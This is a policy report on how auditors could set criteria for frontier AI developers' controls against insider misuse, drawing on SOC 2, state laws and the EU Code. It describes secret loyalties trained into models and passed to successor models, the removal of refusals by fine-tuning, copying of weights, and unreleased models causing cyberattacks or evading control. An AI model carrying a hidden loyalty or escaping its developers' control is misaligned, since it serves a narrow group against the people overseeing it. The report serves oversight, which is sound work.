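# Criteria for auditing frontier AI developers' controls against insider misuse

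## Insider misuse of frontier models and the controls against it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An insider is an employee, executive or contractor with authorized access to a developer's models or systems. Insider misuse means exploiting that access to use, alter or copy a model for harmful or illegitimate purposes. Developers have safeguards of varying strength against such misuse. An outside auditor could test whether these safeguards work, but would need a stated benchmark to compare them with. The criteria used in SOC 2 audits provide a benchmark for information security, but there is no agreed benchmark for insider misuse of AI models.

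### Weights, unrestricted models and internal deployment

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, to make an assistant that refuses dangerous requests, but someone else can use it to remove those refusals.

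An unrestricted model, which developers often call "helpful-only", is a version without the usual refusals or filters. Developers make these versions because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, if it refuses to discuss them. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published technical document about the model, Anthropic mentions a helpful-only version that "does not include any safeguards". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used such a version in a trial of how far the model helps people with virology protocols. Anthropic also measured how well the helpful-only variant of a later model, Mythos 5.1, could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result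 as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. A company that can automate its own research with a model gains on its rivals and has less reason to sell them that model.

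Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect a very strong model, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before it let staff use an early version widely. The review looked for signs that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. Misuse by staff was not its subject. Insiders had the model from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. (Some outside partners had been using it for several of those weeks, so the period in which insiders had it almost to themselves was shorter.)

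Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that the model had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one case, the model chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work and said it did not plan a general release.

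The gap between internal access and public release varies. Delaney and colleagues put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, the only public figure is three weeks of outside testing, and internal use may have begun earlier. The gap remained in November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about models the public did not yet have.

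*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that much safety testing happens shortly before release, too late to prevent misuse during earlier internal use. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it as soon as it exists, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer and can be tested before sale. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model "for ideological or practical reasons", or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR wants developers to keep their release tests, which guard against misuse by outsiders, but also to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to monitor that use. It adds that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

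*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) has since called for safeguards on "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors", and laws in California and New York now touch on internal use.

### Why insiders might matter so much

In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in detail that misuse by insiders could be catastrophic. They examine how a small group or a single person could use AI to seize a state. They argue that even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems able to replace those people would remove that dependence, and the leaders of the companies that build such systems would be among those best placed to exploit the change.

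Insiders could misuse exclusive access to powerful capabilities. In April 2025 many employees of AI developers could use helpful-only models, and the public got a restricted version some months later. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect fewer employees to have such access in future, because companies will restrict the more dangerous models even among staff and fewer researchers will need access as AI takes over research. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability, and subordinates would find it hard to refuse. A few people might then have abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence that nobody else could match. Outsiders might not know, since no rule in April 2025 required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

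A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. As of April 2025, it would have been very difficult to put one into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took a great deal of technical work and the deception that researchers had managed to train into models was basic and easy to discover. This is forecast to change once AI systems do the development work. An executive could then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successor, and the loyalty could eventually reach systems that governments and armies use. A loyalty is easier to hide when only insiders have access to the strongest AI, because outside auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find it.

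For auditors, the most important claim is that senior executives are the most serious insiders. Executives may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want security that is robust to "even the most senior insiders". This is difficult because security staff in most companies answer to the executives. The threat from executives also complicates the usual advice to keep the list of authorised users short. A short list lowers the risk of leaks, but if only executives remain on it, it concentrates access in the way Forethought warns about. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent parties, including auditors, to share or at least monitor the most dangerous capabilities.

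An obvious objection to these controls is that a leader bent on seizing power could switch them off. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar partly agree. They answer that a company or government cannot alter some safeguards alone, such as the terms of a contract between the two, and that other powerful people may resist the removal of the rest. They also hope that many potential abusers are opportunists who would act only if an opportunity arose, though this is a guess about character. Given this risk, an auditor could test whether an executive can disable a control without anyone else finding out.

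All of this is a forecast. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that the risk factors require AI "much more advanced" than the systems of April 2025. They add that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI has since advanced part of the way. According to Anthropic, models like Mythos Preview can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Forethought lists cyber offence among the relevant capabilities. A coup would require much more than this, including a person who intended to carry it out.

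### Misuse, alteration and copying

Delaney and colleagues distinguish three things a malicious insider might do with an internal model. The insider might misuse it unaltered, for example by using an unrestricted version for a cyberattack. The insider might alter it, by fine-tuning away its refusals or training in a secret loyalty. Or the insider might copy the weights and take them out of the company, where the developer's logs, filters and access rules no longer apply. A safeguard against one of these may be useless against another. For example, logging every conversation with the internal model does not help against a stolen copy running elsewhere.

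Delaney and colleagues treat harm that a model does on its own initiative as a separate threat. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe examples from the summer of 2026, when AI companies ran badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks on firms such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so the incidents support METR's point about harm before release. But MacCarthy and Beier blame the design of the experiments and do not allege that any employee meant to attack anyone. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview also concerned the model's own conduct, and even for that purpose it had limits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis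 of Anthropic's documents, the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use.

Criteria for insider misuse concern misuse by people, rather than models acting on their own. Some safeguards, such as logging, address both, and the distinction can blur. A model that acts on a secret loyalty long after its training does so without a person directing it, but this still counts as insider misuse because a person instilled the loyalty.

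Public evidence of severe insider misuse is thin. The closest case is a mild one at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, repeatedly brought up South African racial politics and "white genocide" on social media. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's messages to the model, not to the model's weights. xAI already had a review process for such changes, but it conceded that the process "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). According to The Decoder, xAI had given a similar explanation for an episode that February, and it now promised stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

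This account comes from xAI itself, and the harm was small, but one employee still got past an existing control. Grok's odd replies were public, and xAI reversed the change within about two days. If the change had been made to a model that only staff use, the public would not have seen the replies.

The lack of worse cases may mean that there have been none, or that nobody outside would have heard of them. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, says that "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Delaney and colleagues add that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Since there is no record of serious harm, the case for criteria rests mainly on what insiders could do and how little anyone else could see of it.

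### Control objectives, controls and criteria

Auditors distinguish between control objectives, controls and criteria. A control objective is the result an organization wants. For morphine on a hospital ward, the objective is that nobody takes it except to treat a patient. Controls are the measures that serve the objective, such as a locked cabinet and a register that two nurses sign for each dose. A criterion is the published or agreed benchmark that an inspector checks against. It might require two signatures for every withdrawal and a stock that matches the register at each change of shift. An inspector who has only the objective can offer little more than an impression, but one who also has the criterion can count ampoules and signatures and reach a finding that a colleague would reach too.

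For AI developers, Forethought's list of technical measures is a reasonable place to start. It includes interfaces that log how people use unrestricted models, permission from several people before anyone gets access to one, and the division of development work among separate teams. It also includes digital fingerprints of the weights, which would reveal tampering. Four candidate control objectives cover most of this ground:

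1. No one person, however senior, can gain access to an unrestricted model without somebody else's approval.
2. No one can fine-tune or otherwise change a frontier model without leaving a record that other people can examine.
3. The company logs insiders' use of its models, and someone other than the user reviews the logs for misuse.
4. No one person can copy or replace the weights alone, because the company divides the necessary powers among several people.

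Controls against insider misuse through fine-tuning look the hardest to audit, because technical staff frequently fine-tune models in ordinary research and any such run could produce a model that acts against its original rules. Forethought calls for more research on how to defend against this.

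## How published criteria make a SOC 2 audit possible

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. Companies that provide services such as data storage commission these reports so that customers do not have to inspect the controls themselves. A SOC 2 examination is a kind of attestation, in which an independent practitioner reports on whether a subject, or a company's claim about it, meets stated criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's national body in the United States, publishes the criteria for SOC 2.

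### From management's claim to the auditor's opinion

The company's management first writes a description of the system behind its service, including the controls. A separate set of AICPA criteria, the description criteria, specifies what the description must cover. Management then makes a written assertion, which *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* divides into three claims. The first is that the description matches the system the company actually ran. The second is that the controls were designed well enough to give reasonable assurance that the company would keep its commitments. The third is that the controls operated effectively throughout the period.

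The auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion on the same three claims. "Reasonable assurance" is a high level of assurance, but not a guarantee. Auditors also aim for it with financial statements, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

All this describes a Type II report. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a single date. It gives no opinion on whether they worked and lists no tests. In the morphine example, a Type I report could establish that the cabinet's lock and the two-signature rule existed on 1 March, while a Type II report could establish whether the nurses signed for each dose from March to August. The difference is large for insider misuse, because an executive could switch off a control for one afternoon in May. A Type I report dated 1 March would not show this,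 but a Type II examination covering March to August might find the gap in the records.

AICPA standards offer two other arrangements that might suit AI developers. In a direct examination, the auditor measures the subject against the criteria without management having done so first, as the Journal of Accountancy explained when the AICPA introduced the service. This arrangement needs criteria as much as a SOC 2 examination does. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant gives no opinion and reports only the results of procedures that the parties chose, such as a count of logins without a matching approval. Readers must then decide for themselves whether the count is acceptable.

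### The tests for suitable criteria

The attestation standards require criteria to be suitable, and they require that people who use the report can obtain them. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lists four attributes of suitable criteria:

- Relevance: the criteria bear on the subject matter.
- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
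- Measurability: they allow reasonably consistent measurements, which may be qualitative or quantitative.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's intended users.

The international standard for this kind of work, ISAE 3000, has a slightly different list (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable), and the Journal of Accountancy describes it as the foundation of the American standards. Under such tests, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), an auditor cannot examine the claim that a hiring system "is fair", but can examine the claim that it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance, measured in a stated way.

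A criterion can be measurable without using numbers. For example, "The system's owner approved the request before the account existed" is qualitative, but two auditors with the same records would nearly always agree on whether a case meets it.

Whether a set of criteria is complete depends on who will read the report. A SOC 2 report is for the company and for parties who know the system well enough to understand the report, such as customers, business partners and some regulators. A customer mainly wants to know whether its data are safe. If an insider used an unrestricted model for a cyberattack, the victims might not be customers of the developer and might have no right to see the report. A set of criteria can therefore be complete for customers and still leave out most of what a legislator would want to know.

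The availability requirement is easier to meet because the AICPA publishes its criteria. Anyone with a free account can download the current text, which was posted in 2023. Without the text, a reader would learn that a company had passed but not what the criteria required.

### Why the AICPA's criteria count as suitable

A SOC 2 auditor does not have to argue that the criteria pass the four tests, because the attestation standards treat criteria issued by a body that the AICPA's governing Council has designated as "by definition, considered suitable". The Council has designated the Assurance Services Executive Committee to issue criteria. The committee also consulted the public. IAS Plus' *Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017) records that the AICPA released a draft in September 2016, and the final criteria followed in 2017.

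A Journal of Accountancy article on an earlier edition of the standards explains the reasoning behind the shortcut. Experts who follow due process, for example by publishing a draft for public comment, ordinarily produce suitable criteria. If the criteria come from a group that skipped this process or does not clearly represent the public interest, the auditor has to apply the four tests and should decline the work if the criteria fail. The presumption therefore depends on who wrote the criteria and how, and is not evidence that companies meeting them suffer fewer breaches. It also does not apply to a new subject, since criteria that are relevant to information security may not be relevant to the misuse of a model.

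Nobody with this standing has issued criteria for insider misuse, so an auditor would have to use criteria written for that particular audit. Brown, whose firm BABL AI certifies algorithm auditors, argues that the lack of issued criteria is now the main obstacle to auditing AI systems generally. He cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms under rules the European Commission modelled on ISAE 3000. The big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Hardly any criteria existed for that, so each firm devised its own.

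This is moderately good news for controls against insiders. Most of them are procedures, such as approvals, logs and divided duties, which auditors could probably test with skills they already have. But judging whether a monitoring tool detects misuse is closer to the work that went badly in Europe.

### The trust services criteria

The SOC 2 criteria are called the trust services criteria. There are 61 of them in Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a plain-language listing of the AICPA's text. Thirty-three are common criteria, which apply to every SOC 2 examination and fall into nine series:

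| Series | Subject | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment: integrity, board oversight, accountability | 5 |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 |
| CC3 | Risk assessment, including fraud | 4 |
| CC4 | Monitoring of the controls themselves | 2 |
| CC5 | Choice of control activities | 3 |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 |
| CC7 | System operations: detecting and handling incidents | 5 |
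| CC8 | Change management | 1 |
| CC9 | Business disruption and vendors | 2 |

The 17 criteria in CC1 to CC5 come from a general framework for internal control by COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies. The AICPA added the rest for information systems. The common criteria are enough for a report on security. A company can also choose to cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, each of which adds criteria (18 for privacy).

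Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" that describe what a good control might look like. These are not binding, so management may adapt or replace them, and the auditor need not assess whether the company has addressed each one. When the AICPA updated the document in 2022, it changed only the points of focus (EY, *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria*, 2022). The document also does not prescribe particular controls (Colby, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, 2023). The company chooses its own, and the auditor judges whether they satisfy the criterion.

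*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on revised criteria that would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also consulting on the description criteria, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). The draft that Umesh describes has new points of focus on AI, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data). Some of these could apply to insiders, who might use the data to train a secret loyalty into a model. But Umesh does not list misuse of a model by its developer's own staff among the topics, and points of focus would not oblige a developer to act.

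### Testing the granting and removal of access

CC6 is an example of a criterion an auditor can work with. CC6.2 requires a company to register and authorise users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials once a user is no longer authorised. CC6.3 adds that the company should base access on people's roles and consider least privilege (no more access than the job needs) and segregation of duties (no one person able both to carry out and to conceal a harmful act).

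Take an imaginary cloud company with three controls. The owner of each system approves every new account before IT staff create it. IT staff disable a leaver's accounts within one working day. And each quarter the owner goes through the list of users and strikes out anyone who no longer needs access. An auditor doing a Type II examination over six months might proceed like this:

1. The auditor gets a list of all accounts created in the period, drawn from the system itself. Starting from the approval tickets would be a mistake, because an account that nobody approved has no ticket.
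2. The auditor picks a sample of accounts and looks for the approval behind each, checking that it came from the system's owner and that its date is earlier than the account's. Say there were 240 new accounts and the auditor picks 25. If one approval came two days after the account opened, the auditor records a deviation, an instance in which the control did not work as described.
3. For removals, the auditor takes the personnel department's list of leavers and compares each departure with the time at which the person's accounts stopped working.
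4. For the quarterly review, the auditor looks for evidence that it took place and that IT staff really did remove the people whom the owner struck out.

An examiner also needs to check the lists themselves. The revised standards that the AICPA proposed in 2026 would have the examiner obtain evidence that such information is accurate and complete.

None of this requires judging anyone's character or intentions, which is why it works. However, the limit of one working day comes from the company's own control, and CC6.2 contains no deadline. A company that allowed itself a week could also pass if its auditor found a week reasonable. The 2022 points of focus do encourage speed. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* mentions immediately restricting access for dismissed remote employees.

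### Misuse with authorised access

An AI developer could apply the same tests to its unrestricted model instead of a cloud service. A researcher who studies whether the model helps with dangerous virology asks for access, and the model's owner approves. Her name is correctly on the list each quarter because her job requires access. If she used the model one evening to plan a cyberattack, the company would still pass every test in the previous example, because the tests establish only whether it authorised her access.

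The problem is worse with executives, the insiders who most worry Forethought. The usual evidence for CC6 is an approval from the asset's owner. A chief executive may be the owner or employ the owner, so the auditor would find a valid approval even if nobody had felt free to refuse it.

The main purpose of the AICPA's criteria is to protect information and systems for a company's customers. Their definition of the security category starts with protection against "unauthorized access" and "unauthorized disclosure", which is reasonable because these are most of the danger to customer data. But access to a model that can find flaws in most of the world's software is useful for many things outside an employee's job, while a bank clerk's access to an account is fairly narrow.

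Management also decides much of what the auditor looks at. A SOC 2 examination generally covers the system that provides a service to customers, as management describes it. A model that only staff use provides no such service, so it can fall entirely outside the examination. OpenAI already obtains SOC 2 reports, but they may not cover its internal use of models.

Management also sets the objectives. Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination these objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from them. Its example is CC6.4, which covers physical access to places such as data centres. An auditor would assess whether the restrictions are good enough for the company to keep its commitments. A developer may have promised its customers privacy and a reliable service without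 promising anything about its researchers.

Commitments to customers can take the form of public statements, and system requirements can reflect laws and industry guidelines. If a developer publicly promised its customers that no one person could open an unrestricted model alone, and included that model in the system boundary, its SOC 2 auditor could test the controls behind that promise. But the developer decides whether to do this, and a company with weak controls has a strong reason not to make the promise.

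The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination normally covers a whole organisation, and the general public can read the report. But management sets the cybersecurity objectives, so a developer could leave out misuse by its own executives.

### Could the existing criteria stretch far enough?

An experienced SOC 2 auditor might reply that this reads the criteria too narrowly. The AICPA's fuller account of security includes controls against "misuse of software" and against the circumvention of segregation of duties. CC3.3 requires companies to consider fraud, and its points of focus extend to how management itself might justify inappropriate acts. Several of the criteria from CC5 to CC8 then seem to fit the four control objectives for AI developers quite well:

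- CC5.1 concerns the choice of controls, and one of its points of focus is that management separates incompatible duties or finds an alternative. That could support approval by more than one person.
- CC6.7 restricts the movement and removal of information to authorised users, which would cover copying the weights.
- CC7.2 requires monitoring for anomalies that suggest malicious acts. Its points of focus include "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", which is very nearly a definition of insider misuse.
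- CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to software and data. Fine-tuning is arguably such a change, and the 2022 points of focus add that nobody should approve or test their own work.

A developer that wanted its controls against insider misuse examined could present them under the headings of the published SOC 2 criteria, and an auditor could easily match each control to a heading.

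The SOC 2 criteria do not clearly require specific controls against insider misuse of a model. The most useful wording, on separated duties and authorised personnel, is in the points of focus, which a company does not have to follow. The binding text of CC7.2 covers anomalies in system components, but a conversation in which an insider misuses a model may look like any other unless somebody examines its content. CC6.7 also depends on who is authorised. CC8.1 is better suited to changes in the customer product than to a researcher's fine-tuned copy of a model, which may never enter the system that management described. None of these criteria specifies how much use a company must log, how soon someone must review the logs, or whether the reviewer may report to the person whose use is logged.

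Two developers could therefore both receive favourable opinions even if one had serious controls on insiders and the other had almost none. A customer might notice the difference by reading the list of tests in a Type II report, but could not tell just from knowing that both companies had "passed SOC 2".

### Rewriting "prevent insider misuse"

To make up the difference, someone has to write criteria aimed at insiders. The following drafts are illustrations and come from no standard. They begin with the objective as a company might put it in a policy:

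> The company prevents insider misuse of its models.

This is relevant and little else. It is not measurable, because an auditor cannot count misuse that nobody noticed, and a company that never looks will have a spotless record. It is not objective either, since the company decides afterwards what was misuse. Borrowing from CC6 gives a second attempt:

> Only authorised staff have access to unrestricted models.

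An auditor can measure this with the account lists and approvals described above. But it has lost much of its relevance, because the researcher planning a cyberattack and the chief executive both satisfy it. The criterion has to deal with what people do once they have access:

> The company monitors insiders' use of unrestricted models.

Relevance is back, but "monitors" could mean a log that nobody opens, or one that the user's own assistant reviews. A fourth draft specifies the record, the reviewer and the deadline:

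> Throughout the period, the company recorded every session in which an employee, executive or contractor used an unrestricted model, and no user could alter the records. The company screened the records for every kind of use it forbids its customers. Within five working days of each alert, a person who did not report to the user, directly or indirectly, compared the session with the purpose of the user's access and recorded a decision.

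An auditor can now check the log for missing sessions against the servers' own records of when the model ran, then compare the date of each alert with the date of the decision. Five days is an arbitrary figure, but any stated figure lets two auditors reach the same result. The draft is more objective because the list of forbidden uses already exists for customers and the company cannot shorten it to suit a member of staff. Under the rule about reporting lines, someone outside management, such as an independent director, would have to review the chief executive's sessions, which is awkward but probably right, since everyone in the company reports to the chief executive.

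Completeness is the hardest of the four tests for this draft to pass. The draft does not cover fine-tuning or the copying of weights, and a company could meet it with screening software that misses most misuse, so it would fail as a criterion for "insider misuse". It could pass as a criterion for the recording and review of staff use if the report carried that narrower title and its intended readers understood that it did not measure detection rates. The developer would also have to publish the criterion or print it in the report. Because no designated committee issued the draft, the auditor would have to judge its suitability before accepting the work, and decline the work if the draft was unsuitable.

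## What laws, standards and developers already specify

An auditor writing criteria for insider misuse can draw on several documents. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. Other sources include a guide to reporting on internal use, a catalogue of controls with audit procedures, and developers' own published frameworks. Nearly all touch on insiders, but most leave the developer to decide what its controls should achieve.

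### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 was the first US law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

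Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, two of which bear directly on insiders. The company must describe how it secures the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. A third topic, the company's review of its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", could also cover insiders.

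Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company that accurately described weak controls would comply. But the law does turn specific promises into duties. A developer that promises two approvals for every copy of the weights must obtain them, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does (statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt). Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

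New York's RAISE Act has almost the same list. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), differs from SB 53 in two ways that might help an auditor. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and a new state office may make rules, including rules that require developers to report or publish more. The office could use this power to demand figures on insider access.

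EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced the unit on 17 November and that developers must register by 1 January. The governor has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A kill switch would do little about an employee misusing a model that works as intended.

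Congress could still override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such proposal in June.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the definition leaves out a good deal of insider misuse. The risk must be that a model contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

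- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An insider who used an unrestricted model to develop a biological weapon would clearly fall under the first kind. The researcher in the earlier example, who plans a cyberattack with the model one evening, is a harder case. The attack might count if she sets the model running and goes home, but if she directs it step by step, a human is supervising and the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. A secret loyalty is also hard to classify, at least until the model acts on it. The list omits seizing political power, the harm that most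 concerns Forethought. A framework could therefore deal thoroughly with catastrophic risk as the law defines it and still leave out much of what an audit of insider controls should cover.

The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Accessing, copying or modifying the weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company caught an employee who had copied the weights before anyone was hurt, this part of the definition would not require the company to report it. According to the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some incidents to those that cause actual harm. So an auditor checking a company's record of insider incidents against the state's would probably find little in the state's record.

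Outsiders will also learn little from the periodic reports, which are confidential and exempt from public records requests in both states. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly. Developers must publish a "transparency report" when they deploy a new model, but both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not require one.

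One argument for some of this secrecy is that a malicious insider could use details of the safeguards to get round them. Delaney and colleagues want much fuller reporting, but for this reason they recommend putting the material on insiders in a confidential annex. The argument supports keeping details from the public, but not from an auditor.

### An audit requirement without criteria for insiders

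Illinois will require audits starting on 1 January 2028, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, and describes the Illinois law as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works.

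The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

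The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people with enough power to implement them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

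These are good powers for an auditor to have, but the auditor checks compliance with a section that largely covers the same ten topics as SB 53. That section requires the company to have a framework, publish it and follow it, so the auditor mostly checks insider controls against whatever the company chose to write in it.

When auditors check developers against their own frameworks, a developer with much better controls can get a worse report. For example, one imaginary developer states in its framework that two people from different departments approve every copy of the weights. Its auditor examines 200 copies, finds three with only one approval, and reports the deviation. A second states that it applies "appropriate access controls" to its weights, but in practice any senior engineer can copy them alone. Its auditor finds that access controls exist and has little basis for reporting a deviation.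 After these reports, the first developer's lawyers may well suggest vaguer wording for next year.

In the required assessment of internal controls, an auditor might criticise the second company's controls whatever its framework promised, but the section does not define adequate controls. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If these include the AICPA's attestation standards, the auditor should decline to give an opinion against wording as hard to measure as "appropriate access controls", yet the company must by law have the audit done. Auditing firms might resolve this conflict by each devising their own criteria, as they did under the Digital Services Act. They have about a year before the requirement starts.

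### The European duty to protect against insiders

Delaney and colleagues report that Appendix 4.4 of the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models obliges signatories to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. The Code therefore requires companies to achieve a result, while the American laws mainly require them to describe what they do. The Code also defines the "use" of a model to include use by the signatory, which helps bring internal deployment within its scope.

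The Code binds only developers that have signed it. Others must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify whether internal use is in scope.

An auditor cannot tell from the duty to protect against insider threats alone how much protection is enough. The first draft in the previous section, "the company prevents insider misuse of its models", has the same weakness. Other parts of the Code require signatories to send the European AI Office a description of all the security measures they have implemented and an account of how they have used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. Signatories must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. An auditor with these documents could at least test whether the described measures exist and work.

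### Indicators of insider risk

Delaney and colleagues provide the most detailed list of what to report about insiders. Their guide, published in April 2026, offers developers a single reporting format that would serve for California, New York and the EU. The guide is a recommendation, and on insider threats it deliberately goes beyond current industry practice.

The guide divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective might. For insiders, these work as follows:

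- Means covers what a malicious insider could do with the internal model that he could not do with a public one. The evidence includes experiments on whether the model helps experts to develop weapons, scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and whether the model refuses clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff.
- Motive covers how likely it is that someone on the staff wants to do harm. The evidence includes background checks for high-risk roles, violations of security rules (malicious or not), and the number of people whom the company flagged as a concern.
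- Opportunity covers whether that person could act undetected. The evidence includes counts of staff at each level of access, logging, approval rules, and tests in which specialists try to defeat the controls as an insider would.

The developer combines this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The safety case should argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. An unrestricted version of an old model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the public version, so it still belongs in the report.

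Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken as models improve. A company could hardly argue that insiders gain nothing from a model like Mythos Preview. Arguments from motive are also limited, because even excellent vetting will miss some people, particularly foreign agents. Companies therefore have to rely mainly on arguments from opportunity, the area where auditors have the most experience.

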